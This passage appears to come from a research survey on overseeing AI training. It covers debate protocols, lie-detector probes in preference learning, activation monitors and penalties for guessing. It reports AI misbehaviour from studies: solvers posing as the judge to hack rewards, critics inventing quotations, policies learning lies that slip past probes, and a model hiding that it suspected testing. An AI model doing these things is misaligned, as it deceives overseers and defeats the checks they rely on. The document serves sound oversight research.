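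A language model generated all the training feedback and outcomes, and real people took part only in the evaluation. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation need not encourage deception, because the simulator can predict outcomes without seeing what the assistant said. The assistant's statements then can't directly influence the prediction. But the assistant can still learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a medicine will work, simulated customers who take it will report good results, and training will reward the assistant for recommending it.

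In the shop, this risk was small because the table of product features determined how each purchase turned out, so giving the rater hindsight was equivalent to letting them check the answer. Career or medical advice has no such table, and its effects may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

Ratings given in hindsight also fail to reflect harm that the user never discovers. In the study with real people, those who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so an assistant could have talked them out of a good purchase without losing approval. The booking assistant avoided losing approval in a similar way when it began discouraging users from travelling.

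## Can a debate between models keep a weak judge accurate?

A policy can learn to exploit the fixed blind spots of a critic such as CriticGPT. Debate is meant to prevent this by training the critic alongside the policy. The policy answers a question, the critic attacks the answer, and a judge decides who wins. The two models' rewards add up to a constant, so when the policy finds a new way to mislead the judge, the critic gets more reward by exposing it.

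### Why lying might be harder than exposing a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. In its version, two agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements to a human judge. For example, when the question is where to go on holiday, one agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge likes Bali until the first agent points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until neither agent expects to change the judge's mind.

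The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails, and the judge then has to examine only that part.

Suppose an agent reports how many prime numbers there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion. If the total is wrong and the agent splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, at least one of those counts must also be wrong. The opponent points to a wrong half, the agent splits that one, and after 40 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count it was split from, and then whether that last number is prime.

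Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge that can only make quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one debater, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a proof it can check.

In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, a classifier that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to say in advance which digit it would argue for, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. The honest agent's win rate fell to 74.4% if the liar could switch to a different digit during the game.

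The theorem assumes the players have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knows which half is wrong. It also assumes the judge decides the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a sound argument that contradicts what they already believe.

### Training a solver against a critic

The first strong evidence that debate can work in training came from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers used an answer key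 only to measure results and to train one model for comparison.

In each game, a solver wrote a solution and a critic attacked it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r. The same policy played both roles and learned from both, but each role's private reasoning stayed hidden from the other and from the judge.

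Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose at first and then fell. The judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with whether the answer was right. The solver had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, almost all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

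With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The solver still took shortcuts, but it did not learn to impersonate the judge.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that keeps its peak accuracy is much safer to use.

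Part of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that learns more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. However, when they matched solvers against critics from different stages of training, neither side clearly improved after about 40% of the run, so the game seems to have stabilized.

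In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training it sometimes wrote things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because that was the easier way to win. The same happened without a critic, but that solver later exploited the judge. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one instructed to give wrong answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both sides try to win. Models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

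### When the critic fools the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge's weaknesses, another form of judge hacking. In early runs with no limit on length, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. If the critic wins whatever the solver writes, the solver gains nothing by being right, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

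Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for longer ones. Training was stable at all three limits. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, so the limits also deprive the judge of some help.

The limit did not make the critic honest either. It had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only when the solver lost, and late in training it rarely conceded. Sometimes it identified steps the solver had skipped. At other times it quibbled about the wording of the problem, or used bold type and capital letters to insist the solution was wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. They worry more that restrictions meant to stop manipulation could also block substantive criticism.

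The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. The judge stayed most accurate when the solver could rebut the critique, less accurate with a critique alone, and least accurate with neither. Training against the weakened judge with a critique and a rebuttal produced a solver nearly as accurate as training against the normal judge with one critique. The normal judge did not benefit from a rebuttal, because its accuracy was already holding up.

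The critic did more damage in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss. Another team trained Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, it would first agree that the solution looked right, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

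The solver could still improve, probably because training compared several of its attempts at the same problem. A correct attempt needs to win only slightly more often than a wrong one for training to favour it. But the margin is narrow, and a slightly more persuasive critic could remove it. The experiments differ in their models, problems and rules, so they don't show why the judge stayed accurate in one and not in the other.

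### What a useful critic needs

A critic can help only if it knows something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this without training any models. They paired stronger solvers and critics with weaker judges on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. For comparison, the solver argued for its own answer without a critic.

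Adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings. In these pairings the false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate of wrongly rejected answers barely changed. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairings.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its claims without checking them. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Each of the five pairings had either both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking or neither, so they can't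 show which matters more. A developer could still test for both before training by comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's and seeing whether the judge verifies what it reads.

Even a critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may struggle to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained critics using the answer key. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but those rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy to learn from.

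The evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training by sampling many solutions and critiques, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and selecting the ones that the judge scored best for each side. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score without any critique made them less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this, but selecting the most damaging critiques gave almost no further benefit. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

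The two results may be compatible. Reinforcement learning can discover a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next, as the impersonation of the judge showed, while best-of-n sampling treats each problem separately. A fixed critic may withstand a few lucky attempts, but not a policy that has learned over thousands of games what the critic misses. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiments and could not rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

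### Do people judge debates better than models do?

People may be better judges of debates than of single advisers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns for each. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

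| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people who read a debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Those who consulted a single adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, did not improve. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and the percentages imply only about 90 judges. With so few, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The weighted vote is more encouraging, because people who were confident after a debate were right more often.

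The model judges started from much higher accuracy and had less to gain. The changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, but the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Several other models hardly changed. These results may differ from those in mathematics and code partly because a judge can check a calculation or trace a program, whereas in these debates it had to weigh two models' claims about outside facts. A persuasive opponent could only mislead a judge that would already have answered correctly.

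Carro and colleagues assigned each debater its side, so one always had to defend a falsehood. In the original proposal, both agents may choose the true answer, and the hope is that training makes choosing it the best strategy. That requires judges who can resist false arguments. Carro and colleagues tested how well judges do this, but they did not train the debaters.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

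All these experiments used arguments short enough for a critic to read in full. A much longer argument can contain a flaw that neither side can find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report this problem in debates between people about physics questions, and call such arguments obfuscated.

The simplest example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about where the factors lie, and anyone who could do that repeatedly could find them. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so can't reveal it by accident.

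The prime-counting game has the same weakness. It worked because a player with unlimited computing power knows which half of the count is wrong. A real critic may be sure that the total is wrong but still have to guess which half contains the error. If an argument has 1,000 steps and only one is false, a critic who picks a step at random exposes the lie in one of every 1,000 debates on average.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because an honest one may look much like a flawed one. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound and the other says it probably contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build flawed arguments like this on purpose. The debater picks a claim that would support the desired conclusion and that has about an even chance of being true if the conclusion is false. Repeating this many times yields enough plausible false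 claims to support almost any conclusion.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the debate so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. A prover answers the question and divides the argument into smaller claims. An estimator then gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge. If the prover was right about the direction, it gains reward in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise, it loses reward.

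Suppose the prover offers 20 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives every claim a 95% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 95% is too low, it gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can still be certain that the whole argument fails, because it believes one of the 20 claims is false. The prover also gets an initial reward based on how well its answer agrees with the estimator's first guess, so hiding the flaw no longer helps it defend a wrong answer.

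Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator, using a limited amount of extra computation, that holds the prover's average reward to at most

P(the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where d is the number of levels in the debate and η is an error that the estimator can shrink by computing more. An honest prover with a suitable argument is guaranteed an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), so being right pays better as long as η is small enough.

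ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs every one of 20 claims to be true, ρ is 20. An honest prover needs an argument with a low ρ and must be able to answer every claim in it correctly. If the only available arguments for a true answer are fragile, the prover loses even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but it could rule out many true answers. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough to verify in this way.

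The estimator's computation also grows quickly with q, the number of claims at each level. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten claims. With ρ at 4 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only about 1/4,000, which is a weak signal to learn from. An earlier version of the main theorem defined ρ incorrectly, and the researchers have since corrected it.

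The proof describes what the best strategies would achieve, but training may not find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full trial of the protocol with language models and reinforcement learning, using reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They found misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

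## Can lie detectors make a reward model favour honesty?

Raters, critics and judges all work from what the policy writes, but a developer can also look inside the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each layer. If the activations differ between honest answers and lies, a detector could use them to catch a convincing lie, though it would probably still miss honest mistakes.

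### How a linear probe works

The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary three-neuron model. Researchers average its activations over many texts about cats and get, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Those numbers define a direction, and when later activations point in nearly the same direction, the model is probably processing something about cats.

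To find lies, researchers record a real model's activations on answers labelled honest or deceptive, then fit a weight for each of several thousand numbers:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

Here, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w·a is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The model itself doesn't change.

The developer then picks a threshold score above which an answer counts as a suspected lie. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest answers. When Cundy and Gleave fitted a probe to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it caught about 68% of lies while flagging 0.1% of honest answers, and 91% while flagging 1%. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of honest answers.

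The researchers also tested the probe on variations of a single answer. A user asked whether a company's environmental claims had been independently verified, and they had not. The probe gave a false "yes" a probability of more than 0.9999 of being deceptive. When the researchers made the answer true by inserting negations, the probability fell to nearly zero. False answers in Russian and in verse still scored above 0.99. But one false answer that the researchers wrote by hand scored only 0.07, so the probe relies partly on wording.

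### From flagged answers to rewards

Cundy and Gleave built a training method around such probes and named it Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). It is meant for developers who can afford careful checks on only some of their data. It has five steps:

1. A careful, expensive labeller marks a small share of the answers as honest or deceptive.
2. The developer fits a probe to the starting model's activations on those answers and chooses a threshold.
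3. The probe scores the remaining answers. Flagged answers go to the careful labeller and the rest go to a cheap one.
4. The labellers' scores determine which answer in each pair counts as better, and a reward model learns from those choices.
5. The policy first learns to imitate the chosen answers, then trains against the reward model.

The probe is deliberately not used in training after the third step, because training a model directly against a detector can teach it to evade the detector.

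To test SOLiD, Cundy and Gleave had commercial language models write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example lists several facts for an AI assistant, at least one of them awkward, followed by a question about the awkward fact, an honest reply and a deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that use of the app is up 12%.

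A formula played both labellers. It used the payoffs from the earlier break-even calculation: 1 for honesty, 2 for a missed lie and −1 for a caught one. Under the standard formula for comparisons, a missed lie then beats an honest answer 73% of the time, and a caught lie does so 12% of the time. (The original paper gives the second figure as 5%, but its formula yields 12%.)

A developer could instead use the expensive labels to check answers at random. Whether SOLiD does better depends on how rare lies are. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a probe trained on 300 of them catches 80% of lies with a 5% false alarm rate. Finding the 300 lies takes about 3,000 of these labels, and reviewing the flagged answers takes another 15,000. Using the same 18,000 labels on random answers would catch only 15% of lies, too few for honesty to earn more reward than lying.

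### When training produced honesty

The result depended heavily on how the policy learned. With group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy wrote eight answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. After training with a probe that caught 95% of lies, the policy lied in 8% of its answers. With a probe that caught 57%, it lied in 93%, and the probe missed nearly all of those lies. Before any of this training, the Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers.

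Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the fixed pairs without a separate reward model, was much less sensitive to the probe. At a detection rate of 82%, the trained policy lied in 15% of its answers. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to DPO getting only one deceptive answer per question, so that it can learn how often lies win in general but has trouble learning which lies win. GRPO, by contrast, keeps generating new answers and gets a score for each.

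The KL penalty mattered most when the probe was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty pushed deception towards zero. When the penalty's weight, β, was below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were lies that the probe missed. At a detection rate of about 90%, changing the penalty made much less difference. Developers can't count on a strong penalty, though, because, as Cundy and Gleave point out, training for reasoning models uses smaller and smaller values of β.

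The policies that learned to deceive sometimes remained distinguishable from honest ones. Many of the lies from the policy trained with the 57% probe scored just below the training threshold but well above typical honest answers, so a lower threshold would still have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check for this kind of adaptation. They also recommend detection rates above 90%, learning from fixed answers where possible, and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model.

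### Why one third was not enough

With these payoffs, lying earns less reward than honesty on average once the probe detects a third of lies. Yet the GRPO policies needed a detection rate more than twice as high to become mostly honest. The reward model explains much of the difference. The policy is trained on the reward model's estimate of the labellers' points, not the points themselves, and that estimate depends on which responses the reward model can distinguish.

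Suppose first that the reward model recognises lies but can't tell missed ones from caught ones. It then learns a single value for all lies. At a detection rate of d, lies beat honest answers in a share of comparisons equal to

0.73(1 − d) + 0.12d

which is below one half when d is above about 38%. Such a reward model would favour honesty at nearly the same detection rate as the simple calculation.

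If the reward model could perfectly distinguish the lies the probe misses from the lies it catches, it would reward missed lies more than honest answers, whether the probe catches 38% of lies or 98%. A policy that searches hard enough will find those missed lies.

Real reward models fall between these extremes. Where they fall depends partly on the detection rate, which determines how many missed lies the reward model can learn from. Cundy and Gleave had 58,500 pairs for this stage. A detection rate of 60% leaves about 23,400 missed lies, 90% leaves 5,850, and 99% leaves 585. A good probe therefore lowers the average reward for lying and leaves too few missed lies for the reward model to learn what they have in common.

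Cundy and Gleave checked this with a second reward model that learned directly from each answer's points instead of from comparisons. It classified nearly all lies as lies at every detection rate. When the probe caught about 60% of lies, the reward model identified about 70% of the missed ones as missed. That share fell to about 35% when the probe caught 88% of lies, and to almost zero when it caught nearly all of them. Policies trained against this reward model needed a higher detection rate to become honest than those trained against the first.

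They doubt that this is the whole explanation. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the reward model identified rose from 35% to 55%, while the policy's deception rate jumped from around 25% to around 90%. But optimisation can turn a small change in reward into a large change in behaviour, as in the earlier examples, so the jump is not very surprising.

### Results for larger models

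If this explanation is right, the method might get worse as models get larger. A larger reward model needs fewer examples to learn a pattern, so it might learn to recognise the lies the probe misses even when there are few of them. But larger models may also represent lies more clearly, which would improve the probe.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested SOLiD on five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty automatically during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its starting point. With a probe that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.

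The downward trend was clear for Llama at detection rates of 80% or more, even without the 405-billion-parameter model, which had few runs. The evidence was marginal at lower rates. Qwen showed a noisier decline at 90% and 99% and no significant trend at 70% or below. Reinforcement learning also made the larger Llama models more honest at detection rates of at least 90%, since their undetected deception was lower than before training.

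Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the reward model's preference as the chance that it scores a random lie the detector missed above a random honest answer. This preference correlated with deception in the final policy, at 0.52 to 0.87 for the Llama models and 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen. At detection rates up to 80%, larger reward models preferred missed lies more strongly, as the pessimistic argument predicts. At higher rates, size made no significant difference.

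Deception still fell with size because the larger policies had lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the KL limit kept them near that starting point. In most of the experiments, the policy's initial rate of lying predicted its final deception about as well as the reward model's preference did. These are correlations across training runs, so a third factor could explain them.

Some of the improvement may reflect better reading instead of greater honesty. In one example, a wellness programme had reduced stress by only 15%. Before reinforcement learning, the smallest Llama model wrote that the programme "hasn't achieved the desired 15% reduction". The judge, GPT-4o, labelled this deceptive, though it looks more like confusion. Small models probably make more such mistakes. GPT-4o also disagreed with a human labeller on 7 of 50 sample answers, so the final 14% is a rough figure.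 It is harder to explain the whole decline by such errors, because the same judge assessed every model.

### Removing the careful labeller

SOLiD still needs an expensive label for every flagged answer. A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, rejects flagged answers automatically, so the developer needs expensive labels only to train the probe. Cundy and Gleave calculate that SOLiD-Defer saves 48,600 expensive labels in an example with 60,000 lies, a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

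One drawback is that honest answers now also earn −1 when flagged. In Cundy and Gleave's early trials, deception seemed to rise again at detection rates above 90%, where false alarms became common, though much of the rise came from one anomalous policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such rise. At detection rates of 90% or more, both versions ended with roughly 10–20% undetected deception.

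SOLiD-Defer still worked with a probe that flagged roughly half of all honest answers. The earlier break-even formula suggests why. When flagged honest answers earn −1 and the false alarm rate is 50%, the required detection rate rises to 67%. This probe caught 99% of lies, so lies earned nearly −1 on average, while honest answers earned 0.

Still, punishing half of all honest answers could have other drawbacks. It favours honest answers that don't set off the probe, and those may not be the most useful. DolusChat has no measure of usefulness, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test how the training affected the models' other abilities.

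### False alarms on unfamiliar data

The probes worked best when they were trained on the same kind of answers they later checked. Developers will often lack labelled lies from the task they care about, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on other data. This included MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, and a set of 612 simple true and false statements.

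Probes trained on either source kept undetected deception close to the level seen with probes trained on DolusChat, especially in larger models and at high detection rates, but flagged many more honest answers.

| Probe trained on | Answers checked | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | DolusChat | 90% | under 3% above 1 billion parameters |
| MASK | DolusChat, Qwen models | 90% | over 30% |
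| MASK | DolusChat, Llama 8B | 99% | up to about 50% |
| DolusChat replies by other models | Llama 8B's own replies | high | over 50% |

The last row used the same questions but replies from a different source. DolusChat's replies are short and come from commercial models, while Llama's are longer and less tidy. A probe trained on Llama's own replies had far fewer false alarms on them, at least in the 70-billion-parameter model at detection rates up to 90%. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that developers who train on a model's own answers should train the probe on such answers too.

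Probes sometimes transferred better when the activations were read after an added exchange in which the user asks whether the reply was truthful and the assistant says yes. This greatly improved the Llama probe trained on simple statements but made the Qwen probes somewhat worse.

High false alarm rates waste the most checks when lies are rare. Half of the replies in DolusChat are lies, so even a mediocre probe sends mostly lies to the careful labeller. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 answers are lies. A probe with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30% flags 90 lies and 2,970 honest answers, so 97% of the expensive checks find nothing. If the false alarm rate were 1%, about half of the flagged answers would be lies.

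### How far the results carry over

The labellers in both studies followed a fixed formula. The cheap labeller gave every missed lie the same 73% chance of beating the honest answer, whereas real raters catch some lies themselves and also judge answers on many other qualities. Every comparison also paired an honest reply with a deceptive one. In ordinary preference data, many pairs have two honest answers or two misleading ones, and a reward model might learn something different from them.

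The assistant's instructions also contained the facts that contradicted its lies, so the model probably represented the truth somewhere the probe could find it. Wen and colleagues' detector faced a harder problem, and it barely beat guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through reinforcement learning. That model may not have represented its faulty programs as wrong, in which case there was no hidden knowledge to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect probes to have a bigger advantage over text-based monitors when a lie depends on information outside the conversation, but they did not test this.

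Neither study trained reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that reading this reasoning would complement a probe, but that its length could make deception harder to detect. They also note that preference learning is becoming a smaller part of post-training as developers turn to rewards that a program can check, and they have not yet tried SOLiD with those rewards.

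### Where monitors that read activations stand

AI companies are interested in reading activations for reasons beyond training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith).

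Anthropic made the change partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model's text reveals less about what it is doing, monitors that read only text will miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

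Some newer tools produce descriptions instead of a single score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A description is good if it allows an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label examples of lying beforehand. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

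The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

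## Do verifiable rewards stop guessing and bluffing?

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes using an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. For example, a program can check that 17 × 23 is 391 without a rater, a critic or a lie detector. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes training on such rewards as the standard recipe for reasoning models.

A verifiable reward doesn't depend on a rater who could be swayed by a confident tone. An answer key gives a wrong answer the same score whether it is fluent or clumsy, so the invented economic studies in the reading task would have earned no reward.

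However, the program usually checks only the final answer. A model that reaches the right number through a false argument still earns the full reward. (Machine-checked proofs are an exception, because the program checks the argument itself.) The reward also doesn't depend on how sure the model claims to be or what it reports about its own work. A coding assistant can write that it tested its code on large inputs and get the same reward whether or not it did.

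### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most tests of language models don't discourage such guessing, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a random date, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer.

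Some of these errors begin in pretraining. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model can only memorise it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Post-training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but a right-or-wrong reward doesn't encourage this. Popular benchmarks also favour guessing. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

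In the earlier break-even calculation, an accurate answer key would count as a perfect grader, because it detects every wrong answer and never flags a right one. It still rewards guessing, because admitting ignorance earns no more than being wrong. Better detection can't fix that, so the developer has to score wrong answers below admissions of ignorance.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns on average

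q − L(1 − q)

which is above 0 when

q > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40. On average, it gets 66 right and 34 wrong if it answers all 100, and 54 right and 6 wrong if it answers only the 60 easier ones.

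| Penalty L | Score for answering everything | Score for answering only the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 54 |
| 1 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | −36 | 36 |

The cautious model scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.43. It gives 28 fewer wrong answers but also 12 fewer right ones, so an effective penalty will probably lower accuracy somewhat.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured that downside in *TruthRL*. They trained two models on factual questions with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, and compared the results with those from training that gave 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The table shows averages over four sets of questions for one of the models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with and without retrieved documents.

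| Training | No documents: right | No documents: wrong | Documents: right | Documents: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Penalty, with 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without documents, the untrained model abstained on about 15% of questions. Right-or-wrong training eliminated these abstentions. The share of right answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 10.2, roughly what guessing would produce. Compared with right-or-wrong training, the penalty cut wrong answers by more than 60% but lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points. The other model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, lost about 10 points of accuracy.

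Wei and colleagues trace the difference to GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, which reinforces a response only if it scores above the average of its group. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the right-or-wrong reward gives them all −1 and the model learns nothing. When the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions score below average and are discouraged. Training with this reward can therefore make abstaining less common but never more common. With the other reward, an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer, so abstaining becomes more common on questions the model can't answer.

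They also varied the reward for abstaining. On one set of questions, raising it from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it again, to 0.5, cut wrong answers by a further 3.6 points and right answers by a further 6.1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

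### Letting the user set the threshold

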